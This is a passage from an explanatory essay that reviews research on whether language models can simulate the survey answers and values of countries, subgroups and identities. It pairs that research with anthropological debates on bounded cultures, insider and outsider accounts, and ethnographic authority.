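Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. It was higher for Australia, North America and Europe, and it tended to rise with a country's income, internet use and quality of government. These correlations don't establish a cause, but a plausible one is that people in richer countries write more of the text that models learn from. The models, from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5, were old by 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, though the regional pattern resembles the Western default that Durmus and Tao found in other companies' models.

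For example, more than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

Jian and colleagues found that prompting in a group's language can help. When Qwen2.5-72B answered in English as Jordanians, it gave 100% to freedom over security. With the same personas and question in Arabic, it gave 79.2% to security, which 90% of Jordanians choose. Across 27 countries, prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually improved accuracy, although the Llama 3 models got worse in Arabic-speaking countries. These findings are compatible with the poor results in the other two studies, where language was the only clue to the group, because Arabic alone doesn't distinguish Jordan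 from Morocco. Building a model around a language doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Jais, a small Arabic-focused model that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, predicted Jordanians, Egyptians and Moroccans less well than all four of the large general models did.

### How steady the measurements are

All of these results assume that a model has a cultural position to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that researchers may largely have measured the format of the questionnaire. They put 180 of the Durmus questions to five leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed details that should not affect the answers. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the option's text instead of its number.

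Changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So if an audit finds that a model's answers are closer to Germany's than to Turkey's, the result may only reflect the format, such as how the options were numbered.

The clearest example from Khan and colleagues concerns a widely noticed finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated it and also got a ranking of countries. But when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison, so all eleven countries tied.

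They also tried to steer the models by telling them to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, and an automatically optimised prompt only reduced this to about twice as far. Part of this distance is probably an artefact of the comparison, because the dataset records national percentages and so represents each country by a summary of many people's answers. If that summary is an average, it can fall at 2.3 on a four-point scale, while a model has to pick a whole number. A single Nigerian respondent's answers might be just as far from the averages.

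Later work supports the complaint about format, which doesn't depend on this comparison. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the signal researchers want from the variation caused by rewording and repeated sampling, for a dozen models and 88 countries. Changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, about the distance between some countries. The models still clustered near Western, English-speaking countries, so the broad finding held, but people had been reading too much precision into each model's exact coordinates.

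*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found larger models steadier than smaller ones, which suggests that some of the instability may fade as models grow. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average across five rewordings, but the values models showed when deciding what to do in described situations varied by only 2.5%. Perhaps researchers should ask for decisions instead. However, the 2025 study also found that models' stated values correlate only weakly with their choices of action, so steady decisions don't show that the questionnaires value proxies rely on are reliable.

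Jian and colleagues offer a more direct defence. They wrote their personas in five formats, including first person, second person and a bare list of attributes, and average accuracy changed by less than 1.3%. An average over thousands of subpopulations can stay stable while individual answers vary widely, so this result supports comparisons between many countries better than it supports a claim about one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown such tests to be fundamentally invalid. But a single run with a single prompt is very weak evidence about any country, so analysts should at least vary the format and report how much the answer changes.

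### The case against bounded cultures

Suppose that engineers fixed all of this, and a model gave the same answer for Nigeria however anyone asked. Many anthropologists would still object to the question. Their argument has three main premises, which come from different authors:

1. What makes people members of a group is that they and others classify them as members, and not that they share a set of values or customs.
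2. Members of any group disagree, contradict themselves and change, and sentences of the form "the Nigerians value X" leave this out.
3. A category of people doesn't think or want anything. Particular people and organisations do.

If all three are true, "Nigerian" does not name something that has values, so there are no Nigerian values for a model to report.

The anthropologist Fredrik Barth supplied the premise about membership in his introduction to *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969). He pointed out that ethnic distinctions last even where people deal with each other daily and move from one group to the other. Anthropologists had often written as if each people had its own culture, which kept it distinct as long as it stayed fairly isolated. In a chapter of the same book, Gunnar Haaland described Fur farmers in western Sudan who built up herds of cattle, became nomads and came to count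 as Baggara. The boundary between the two groups remained, and such a boundary can also survive changes in customs on either side. Barth concluded that anthropologists should study how people maintain the boundary, since a list of customs would not explain it.

The people a cultural label describes, and their opinions, can change while the label stays the same. A language model standing in for them learns the label's associations from text, some of which is old.

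The American anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod had lived with Awlad 'Ali Bedouin in Egypt. In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), she argued that ethnographers' general statements about "the Bedouin" do harm even when each has some basis. They leave out the quarrels, second thoughts and changes of circumstance in people's lives, so the Bedouin appear to all agree, never change and be more foreign than they are. She proposed writing about particular individuals and what happened to them instead.

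The Russian example fits her description closely. Durmus and colleagues printed the model's explanation for its answer, which was that most Russians would disapprove because of traditional family values and Orthodox morality, but fewer than a third did. Daryani and colleagues provide some evidence on timelessness. They compared models with four waves of the WVS, from about 1999 to 2023, and scored them separately on where a country stood at one time and on how it had changed. The models were accurate on the first but unreliable on the second.

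The sociologist Rogers Brubaker, in *Ethnicity without Groups* (2002), criticised the habit of treating ethnic groups and nations as the actors in social life. He accepted that ethnicity matters, but argued that people can use a category without forming a group in any stronger sense, and that how far they act together varies over time. In Cluj, a Transylvanian city where he did fieldwork, politicians fought for years over Hungarian and Romanian symbols while most residents paid little attention in daily life. Someone who asked what "the Hungarians" of Cluj wanted would mostly have heard from the politicians. A language model used as a proxy for a group's values can lead to the same mistake, because it presents a set of percentages as one view shared by the whole group.

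Survey data offer some support for the idea that countries are not coherent packages of cultural traits. Khan and colleagues clustered 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They then repeated the clustering with fewer dimensions. With very few, the clusters matched the original ones little better than chance, both for the human scores and for the models' answers. Similarity between two countries in one respect is thus a poor guide to whether they are alike in the others.

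Still, the argument is narrower than its more enthusiastic readers suppose. The statement that 70% of a country's adults favour a law doesn't presuppose a shared culture, a sharp boundary or a national mind. It describes everyone in a category, and Brubaker accepted the use of categories. The argument does rule out inferring from the percentage that "this is what the country values", and a value proxy relies on that inference whenever it returns one answer.

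### How much a country still predicts

The obvious reply is that the label works. If we know nothing about a stranger except their nationality, we can guess many of their opinions better than before. Jian and colleagues checked this in the human data by comparing subpopulations that were alike in everything but one attribute. Changing the country made by far the largest difference:

| Attribute changed | Average divergence between the two groups' answers |
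|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

Some subpopulations had as few as eleven members, so chance alone would produce some divergence in every row. Removing this chance divergence would probably make the country's lead look larger.

A fairer test would compare country with all the other attributes combined. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) came close to this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, though they were studying something slightly different. They gave questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without a persona. For each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, they calculated how closely the person agreed with each model, then tried to predict that agreement from what they knew about the person.

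Country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation for most models, at least as much as 15 other traits combined, including education, income, religion, age and occupation. Country and these traits together explained 28% to 43%, so neither was merely a proxy for the other. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country a similar mix of traits, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Lower income or greater religiosity alone therefore doesn't explain why Bulgarians disagree with the models more than Swedes do.

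The result depended on the questions. On the survey's 21 items about basic values, the traits explained much more than country did for all the GPT and DeepSeek models and for one of the two Mistral models. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained clearly more. The paper suggests that the wider set of questions, which covers current political issues, may reflect a country's politics and media. It also describes an older dispute, in which Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defended nations in 2021 as powerful cultural units. The results can support either view, depending on whether "values" means basic priorities or opinions about current issues.

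Some of the apparent difference between countries may also come from the surveys. A question's meaning can change in translation. Wightman and colleagues also cite Alemán and Woods's warning that the WVS value scales do not support meaningful comparison outside rich, long-established democracies.

Country is a good predictor, probably the best single one available, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. This doesn't contradict Barth. People under one government share schools, laws and news, which can make their answers more alike without giving them a common, bounded culture. Similarly, a postcode can predict votes without its residents sharing a worldview. Country's predictive value justifies including it in the prompt for a survey substitute, along with whatever else is known. It is a much weaker justification for a value proxy, which relies on country alone.

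### Singapore

If "Singaporean" is too broad a proxy for values, a smaller unit such as "Singaporean, Malay, Muslim" might be narrow enough. Singapore is a demanding place to test this because it has a Chinese majority, large Malay and Indian minorities, and substantial numbers of Buddhists, Muslims, Christians, Hindus and people with no religion.

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (April 2026), Tan and colleagues sorted the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the WVS into 98 overlapping subgroups of at least 30 people, each defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They recorded each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions, then asked models to give that answer in the persona of a typical member.

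GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was right 57.4% of the time on the 48 subgroups in the main test. A model could get 49 of the 214 questions right while ignoring the persona, because every subgroup had the same most common answer to them. But many of the questions have ten options, which makes them hard to get right by guessing.

Accuracy differed between subgroups, averaging 48.5% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34 and 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44 across seven small open models. Tan and colleagues report that the models did better with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. GPT-4.1's accuracy for the worst subgroup in a set was, on average, 19% below its accuracy for the best.

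The figures by religion complicate the picture of a favoured majority:

| Subgroup | Respondents | Accuracy, average of seven small models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Protestant | 327 | 49.4% |
| Chinese, no religion | 450 | 48.6% |
| Chinese, Catholic | 95 | 46.5% |
| Chinese, Buddhist | 517 | 44.4% |
| Indian, Hindu | 109 | 44.3% |
| Malay, Muslim | 227 | 44.0% |

Chinese Buddhists are the largest group here, and the models simulated them hardly better than they did Malay Muslims. The apparent advantage for Chinese personas comes mostly from those who are Christian or have no religion, whose outlook may be closest to the views found in Western text. Splitting the country into ethnic groups therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the category "Chinese Singaporean" also hides differences between religious groups.

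Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) the small models on the most common answers of 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. The best model, Sailor2-8B, built for Southeast Asian languages, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%, well above GPT-4.1. The training data included Malays and Muslims as separate subgroups but not Malay Muslims, so the models had learned something they could apply to new combinations.

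Whether the training was fair to everyone is harder to say. Tan and colleagues found that it narrowed the gaps between subgroups in accuracy but widened them in the size of the errors, and they warn that fine-tuning can worsen existing bias. They measured the gaps in two ways, both relative. One divides the difference between the best and worst subgroups by the larger of the two figures, and the other divides the standard deviation across subgroups by their average. Their averages for the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity allow a check in absolute terms:

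| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best and worst subgroup | 48.9% and 38.1% | 67.7% and 55.2% |
| Gap in points | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Gap relative to the best | 22% | 18% |
| Average error as a share of the scale, worst and best subgroup | 31.3% and 23.2% | 21.5% and 14.5% |
| Gap in points | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Gap relative to the worst | 26% | 33% |

The result reverses when the gaps are measured in points, with the accuracy gap growing and the error gap shrinking. Every one of these subgroups improved. Malays aged 55 to 64 gained the least in accuracy after starting with the second-lowest accuracy, so the worry about who benefits is reasonable. But the claim that training widened the gaps depends on how one expresses them.

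A newer model still simulates Singaporeans imperfectly. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of the same 2,012 people and compared its answers on immigration and ethics with theirs. The model's average answers were moderately accurate, but it understated how much people differ. The pattern of which opinions tend to go together also bore little resemblance to the human one.

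A deeper difficulty with the 57.4%, and with the 72.0%, is the target. Tan and colleagues define a subgroup's view as its most common answer. To find out which topics divide Singapore, they score each question by how evenly the subgroups' most common answers are spread over the options:

$$\text{score} = \frac{-\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)}{\log_2 \min(|S|, |C|)}$$

Here *p(m)* is the share of subgroups whose most common answer is *m*, |*S*| is the number of subgroups and |*C*| is the number of answer options. The score is 0 when all the subgroups have the same most common answer. For example, suppose people in 12 subgroups, divided by sex and age, are asked how worried they are about a war. "Very much" is the most common answer in the four subgroups of women over 34, and "not much" is the most common in the other eight. With four answer options, the score is 0.46.

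The score of 0.46 may reflect a deep division between older women and everyone else, but it would be the same if "very much" had beaten "not much" by a single respondent in each of the four subgroups and lost by one in each of the others. The score can also miss large differences. The most common answer in both the United States and Iraq is that people trust their family completely, so the score would record perfect agreement even though 60% give that answer in one country and 95% in the other. When Tan and colleagues ranked the topics again using the full spread of answers, religion still came first, but otherwise the two rankings had almost nothing in common.

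Under this definition, a model standing in for a subgroup is correct only when it gives the subgroup's most common answer. On a ten-point question, it could get full marks for an answer that only a fifth of the subgroup chose. On sex outside marriage, the correct answer for Russia is "morally acceptable", although 58% of Russians did not choose it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring can silence minority views within a subgroup, and that training for it could encourage essentialism, which means treating a group identity as a fixed inner nature that explains what its members think. Abu-Lughod objected to ethnographers who wrote as though all Bedouin agreed. The scoring has a similar problem, because a model that learned to reproduce real disagreement would lose marks.

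## Insider and outsider accounts

Suppose a model told to speak as a blind woman gives an opinion on immigration. The opinion might be one that blind women hold, or one that sighted people would expect them to hold. An accuracy score counts the second case as just another error. Anthropologists treat it as a separate problem because most of them write as outsiders about what members of a group think, and they have long argued about how to do it.

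### Emic and etic

The American linguist Kenneth Pike introduced the standard terms in 1954: "emic" for insider accounts and "etic" for outsider accounts. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces them to two ways of studying speech. Phonetics classifies sounds in any language by how people produce them. Phonemics studies which differences in sound matter to the speakers of one language. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the "r" in "great" differently, but English speakers hear the same word. The difference between "r" and "l" matters to them because it distinguishes "rip" from "lip". Pike dropped the "phon-" from "phonemic" and "phonetic" and applied the distinction to all human behaviour.

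An insider, or emic, account describes what people do in terms they themselves use and recognise. An outsider, or etic, account uses an observer's terms, which the observer has often chosen in advance to compare groups. In one of Pike's examples, an observer could record that the members of any household in the world ate together in the morning, but only people who have the category "breakfast" can say they are having breakfast. In another, two politicians make the same speech in parliament, one to promote a bill and the other to delay it.

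Pike thought the insider's terms gave the deeper understanding. The anthropologist Marvin Harris disagreed, and his work on cattle in southern India shows why. Farmers told him that they fed male and female calves equally and that more males died because males were weaker. Hindu rules forbade them to slaughter cattle, and they had no use for male work animals. Harris concluded that they were culling the male calves by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. If he was right, the farmers' own account was wrong about both how they fed the calves and why more males died.

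The big surveys are mostly etic, or outsider, accounts. The World Values Survey (WVS) puts the same questions to people in every country it covers, and researchers place the answers on an axis from "survival" to "self-expression", words that few respondents would use about themselves. A model that matches WVS percentages reproduces how members of a group answer an outsider's questions. That is enough for comparing countries, but it doesn't show that the model could describe a group in the group's own terms.

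Pike argued that scholars' categories were only the insider terms of their own community. Harris replied that anthropologists who believed this would have to give up on a science of human life. Anthropologists have mistaken their own categories for universal ones. Schmer-Galunder (2026) says in *Culture in the Code* that they did so largely in the service of colonial administrations, and that work on aligning AI with human values is now about where anthropology was in 1920.

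Mostowlansky and Rota warn against equating "emic" with "insider" and "etic" with "outsider" in the ordinary sense, since the terms concern how someone describes a group rather than who describes it. A Nigerian statistician who sorts Nigerians into international occupational classes gives an etic account, while a Danish ethnographer who works out what Yoruba speakers mean by a word gives an emic one. Experiments on language models usually sort answers by who wrote them, which is easier to establish than whether an answer is emic or etic.

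### Understanding without joining

Bronisław Malinowski, who did much to invent modern fieldwork, told anthropologists to grasp "the native's point of view". After his death, his widow published his field diary, in which he was rude about the people he lived with and often wished he were somewhere else. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, thought most of the resulting scandal missed the point. If Malinowski had understood these people without much fellow feeling, anthropologists could not be relying on a special gift for empathy, and they needed another explanation of how they understood the people they studied.

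Geertz borrowed the terms "experience-near" and "experience-distant" from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept is one that people would naturally use to describe what they or their fellows feel, think or see, such as "love". An experience-distant concept is one that specialists use, such as "object cathexis", a psychoanalyst's term for emotional investment. The difference is one of degree, and "phobia" falls somewhere between "fear" and the more technical terms. A good account needs both kinds, so an ethnography of witchcraft should draw on the witches' own concepts as well as the specialist's.

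Geertz argued that an ethnographer can understand how members of a group see themselves without becoming a member. In his account, people make sense of themselves through things that others can observe, such as words, titles, manners and ceremonies. They rarely notice that they are using concepts, so a member who uses them fluently may be unable to explain them. An outsider can work out these concepts by moving back and forth between small details and a picture of the whole, using each to correct the other. Geertz compared this understanding to getting a joke or grasping a proverb.

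In Java, Geertz met a young man whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a fixed smile and apologised for her absence. The Javanese whom Geertz knew treated inner feeling and outward conduct as separate realms, and believed a person had to make each smooth. The man told Geertz he was trying to do both. An observer who values sincerity might instead think he was hiding his grief.

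This argument helps the case for language models. Geertz was not Javanese either, and a model has learned from an enormous record of people's public words. Its descriptions therefore cannot be dismissed only because a machine does not know what it is like to belong to a group. But Geertz explicitly rejected the method of imagining himself as a rice peasant and then seeing what he thought, because that would have fitted the peasant's life into a Western idea of a person. A persona prompt asks a model to do something very similar. Asking it to describe how Javanese people think about the self would be closer to Geertz's method. In the WVS tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, three of four models also did better when asked to predict what someone from a country would answer than when told to answer as that person.

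Other anthropologists doubted that Geertz had explained his own authority. *Writing Culture* (Clifford and Marcus, 1986) collected essays on how ethnographers persuade readers that their accounts are true. In one of them, Vincent Crapanzano accused Geertz of attributing thoughts and feelings to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular Balinese person had them. *On Ethnographic Authority* (Clifford, 1983) had already traced changes in what made such writing convincing. It begins with a 1724 engraving of an ethnographer at a writing table among artefacts from the New World and the ancient world. Modern ethnographers instead claimed authority from having been among the people they described.

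A language model writes about a group from texts, without having spent time among its members. Yet its persona answers are in the first person, so they read like the words of someone who was there. A sceptic can ask an ethnographer about dates, notes and informants, but the "I" in a persona answer doesn't refer to anyone who could be questioned in this way.

In *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, Narayan (1993) objected to dividing anthropologists into insiders and outsiders. Her father was Indian, her mother was German-American, and she grew up in Bombay. Colleagues tended to see her as an Indian insider, but villagers in the Himalayan foothills introduced her as a local, a woman from Bombay or, at weddings, a guest who had come all the way from America. M. N. Srinivas had two Indian parents, but he had grown up in a city and studied at Oxford. When he lived in a village in Mysore,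 the headman scolded him for shaving after a ritual bath instead of before it, and the villagers hid scandals about sex and money from him.

Narayan concluded that anthropologists should look for the natives' points of view, in the plural, and examine each researcher's relationship to the particular people studied. The same applies to human answers used as a benchmark, which always come from particular members of a group responding to a particular questioner.

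### Why a persona might sound like an outsider

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, apply the distinction to models. They argue that:

1. Text on the web rarely records its author's race, gender or disability.
2. When an explicit label such as "the Asian person" does occur, the text is usually about such a person, and an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written it.
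3. A model learns what goes with a label from the text in which the label occurs.
4. A persona prompt that uses the label will therefore tend to draw on what outsiders say about the group.

The result is misportrayal, a simulated answer that resembles what outsiders say of a group more than what members say of themselves.

The second premise is the weakest. Wang and colleagues did not count how often members and outsiders use such labels in any training text, and the proportions must vary widely between groups. People also label themselves. Many forum posts begin with something like "As a blind person, I", and a persona prompt looks more like the opening of such a post than like a newspaper article about blind people. A good enough model might learn to distinguish members' writing from outsiders'. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which groups, if any, models misportray.

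### Sixteen identities and 3,200 people

Wang and colleagues chose 16 American identities. Three were racial (Black, White and Asian), three were genders (women, men and non-binary people) and four combined race and gender, such as Black women. The other six were three generations and three disability groups (people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision and people with no disability). For each identity, they recruited 100 members to answer as themselves and 100 outsiders to answer as they thought a member would, for 3,200 participants in all.

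In July and August 2023, they gave the same questions to four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. The prompt told each model to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, such as a non-binary person living in America, and the researchers collected 100 answers for each identity and question. One question was about what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Two more were about political topics on which American survey data showed that the identity made the most difference. Participants and models gave free-text answers to these questions, whereas most earlier studies had used multiple choice.

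To compare texts, the researchers first removed phrases that named the identity. They then used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. For every model answer *m* they found the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an outsider. If *M*, *I* and *O* are the answers from the model, the members and the outsiders, and *d* is the distance between two answers, the average gap is

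$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big[\min_{i \in I} d(m,i) - \min_{o \in O} d(m,o)\Big]$$

A positive gap means the model's answers are more like the outsiders'. Wang and colleagues used five other measures, based on average distances, shared words and a five-point rating of each answer. Six measures on four models give 24 comparisons for the question about living with an identity, and 48 for the two political questions together.

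| Persona | Living with the identity: significantly closer to outsiders | Politics: significantly closer to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models also sounded more like outsiders when they spoke as members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and as women (26 of 48).

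The highest count is for White people, even though the web has many White authors. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they regard it as the norm, so text that does mention it often comes from other people. They suggest that non-binary people and people with impaired vision are misportrayed because others discuss them so much. Both explanations fit the theory, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. Outsiders also write a great deal about Black Americans, yet the Black personas are not among those with the highest counts, perhaps because Black Americans write enough about being Black to balance it.

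GPT-4's answer about immigration is an example of misportrayal. Responding as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", and that its views came more from sounds and descriptions than from pictures. The prompt's definition of impaired vision included colour blindness, which doesn't stop a person from seeing a crowd. Even a blind person has no obvious reason to mention blindness when asked about legal status and family visas.

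The effect disappeared on two annotation tasks. In one, people and personas of different races explained whether short messages were offensive. In the other, people and personas of different genders rewrote gloomy messages more positively. Members, outsiders and models gave much the same answers whatever the identity, so the models had little to misportray. Misportrayal is therefore less of a concern for researchers who want only labels of this kind.

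Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the labels with names that are common in one group and rare in others, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man and Emily Miller for a White woman. Web pages often give an author's name, so a name should lead a model to draw more on text written by members of the group. With names, the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to members' own answers, though differences remained. Llama-2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for White men and women.

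The comparison between label and name prompts is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, but the prompts differed in more than the name. The model had to speak from a group's perspective in the label version and exactly like one person in the name version. That difference alone might reduce generic talk about race. Names also can't improve portrayals of non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because no name reveals either fact.

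For nearly every identity, the models' answers were also less varied than members' answers on almost all of the four measures of diversity. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three points on the five-point rating scale. In answers about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not help enough, because its text turned into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

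A last experiment by Wang and colleagues concerned essentialism, or treating a group identity as the source of people's ideas. GPT-4 more or less did this when it opened a reply to a friend's post with "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man. Some designers use demographic personas only to get a wider range of ideas, for example about the possible harms of a new app. Wang and colleagues tried other personas for this purpose, including star signs, Myers–Briggs personality types and short invented biographies. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without personas based on race, gender, age or disability, and the invented biographies usually worked best. Designers who only want variety therefore don't need to essentialize groups.

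### How far to trust the result

The 24 comparisons for a persona apply six related measures to the same answers from four models, so they are not independent, and one odd set of human answers could affect all of them. Wang and colleagues report that members and outsiders did not differ significantly for many identities, and point out that a model can be closer to one group than the other without the difference mattering much.

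A more awkward problem is that some of the human answers were probably not human. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and marked those that seemed to come from a language model:

| Identity | Suspected machine answers among members | Suspected machine answers among outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |

They left these answers in because they had no reliable way to filter them out of the whole dataset. Machine-written text in the outsiders' set would make the models look more like outsiders. Two of the six measures are especially vulnerable, because a single such text could be the nearest match for many model answers. The pattern across groups is consistent with this. Women and non-binary people, with more suspect answers among the outsiders, are on the list of misportrayed groups, while men and Millennials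 are not. This may be a coincidence, since the numbers are small and nobody checked the sets for White people or people with impaired vision, but it is still a good reason to repeat the experiment with answers collected in person.

Narayan's objection also applies to the samples. This study ended Generation Z at age 26, so a 27-year-old counted as an outsider who had to imitate people a year younger. Of the non-binary members, 80% were White, 81% were under 35, and all did paid tasks on the website Prolific. The models may have differed from the sampled members partly because the models were more like members outside the sample.

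Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problem if developers train them on the same kind of text. They don't extend this prediction to models trained in other ways, for example on text that records who wrote it. Two of their four models were very small even for 2023, and all four are long out of date. The tests of 2026 models by Pew, Verasight, and Kumagae and Kaneko compared simulated answers only with members' answers. Without a sample of outsiders' imitations, these tests can show that a model got a group wrong, but not that it made the same kinds of errors as outsiders.

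Some newer findings are compatible with the argument. Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, as people often do when they describe their political opponents. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues greatly improved small models by training them on subgroups' real answers, so subgroup labels alone had evidently not been enough. But the training would also have improved a model that had little information about Singapore.

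### How well human outsiders do

If misportraying groups makes models untrustworthy, how well people do at the same task should matter too. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked Americans and five models to estimate how groups of other Americans had answered survey questions. One set had 100 questions from Pew surveys on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships, and covered Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White people. The second set used new data the researchers collected on how likely Democrats, Republicans, men and women were to read each of 235 well-known books.

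They measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the true shares *p* and the estimated shares *q*:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If 60% of Democrats agree with a statement and 40% disagree, an estimate of 70% and 30% has an error of 0.1. Across both sets of questions, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B also had lower average errors than people, while GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher one.

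Meister and colleagues also compared members with outsiders, such as Democrats and Republicans who both estimated Democrats' answers. The following figures are for estimates made with only the group's name to go on:

| Error of the estimate | Pew questions | Books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.248 |
| Members of the group | 0.297 | 0.281 |
| Outsiders | 0.322 | 0.273 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.381 | 0.223 |

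(The errors for people are larger here than the overall 0.250, partly because that figure includes estimates made with the help of the group's answers to similar questions.)

Meister and colleagues found no significant difference between members and outsiders, though that may be slightly too strong for the Pew questions. If the margins of error printed for those questions are 95% intervals, as elsewhere in the paper, a direct test would probably find the members' advantage significant. But the advantage is small, and it disappears on the questions about books and when people can see the group's answers to similar questions. People evidently learn little about how other members answer surveys from belonging to a group of tens of millions.

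GPT-4 estimated the Pew answers much better than the groups' own members did. Wang and colleagues had used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. The two findings are compatible because a model can give roughly the right percentage of women who support a law and still sound like a man imitating a woman when it explains why they do.

GPT-4's training data may also have included material about these or similar Pew surveys. It could not have included the answers about books, which Meister and colleagues had only just collected, and GPT-4's lead over people on those questions was small. Giving every option an equal share would have beaten GPT-4, the members and the outsiders.

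Models and people both overestimated how keen Democrats were to read a given book, though people did so by less. Given only a group label, the five models on average predicted that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read it and 25% "very likely". The true figures were 33% and 12%. The models could have learned this stereotype from people's writing, as the argument about labels predicts, but the experiment did not test where it came from.

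The models described groups better than they impersonated them. Across all the tests, which also included questions from international surveys, Claude 3 Opus had an error of 0.226 when it stated percentages and 0.325 when it wrote 30 individual answers. GPT-4's error rose from 0.229 to 0.278. Part of the increase arises because thirty answers can only approximate percentages. Still, the results suggest that asking a model about a group works better than asking it to speak as a member.

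The models did slightly better than people, but Meister and colleagues consider that a low standard, since nobody would replace a survey of Republicans with Democrats' guesses about them. Their participants were also ordinary people paid $12 an hour to give quick estimates. An ethnographer who has spent a year with a group should do better, but two famous disputes show how widely trained outsiders can disagree.

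### Samoa and Tepoztlán

In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), the American anthropologist Margaret Mead described Samoan adolescence as relaxed, with a good deal of casual sex before marriage and little of the turmoil that Americans expected of teenagers. Derek Freeman attacked the book in 1983, five years after her death, and described a strict and often violent society that prized virginity in girls. He later argued that two young women had fooled Mead with jokes about their nights out, and one of them, by then in her eighties, supported his story. The anthropologist Paul Shankman examined Mead's field notes and concluded that she had not relied on these women for her findings about sex.

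Mead and Freeman spent time with different Samoans. Mead was in her early twenties when she worked on the small island of Ta'ū in 1925 and 1926, and she talked mostly with girls. Freeman lived on another island from 1940, learned the language well, received a chief's title and spent much of his time among chiefs. Girls and chiefs are equally Samoan, but chiefs have more reason to uphold the official rules about virginity, and girls know more about how often other girls break them. Samoans have objected to both books.

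Clifford and Marcus raise the possibility that Mead's book gave a partial truth shaped by the concerns of her time. That is a sensible way to read much of it, but calling both accounts partial doesn't settle whether unmarried girls on Ta'ū often had lovers in 1925, which is a question of fact.

The other dispute concerns Tepoztlán, a community south of Mexico City. Robert Redfield studied it in 1926 and 1927 and described a largely contented and cooperative place. Oscar Lewis began a new study in 1943 and found poverty, quarrels, violence and distrust. The community had changed in the meantime, but Lewis did not think the changes could explain such different accounts. Redfield later attributed much of the disagreement to the question behind each book, since he had asked what the people enjoyed and Lewis had asked what they suffered from.

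A persona prompt can contain a hidden question of this kind. Wang and colleagues asked what it is like to be a non-binary person in American society today, and rated the replies by how challenging life sounded. Someone who asked what non-binary Americans enjoy might get a different picture of their lives from the same model and the same people.

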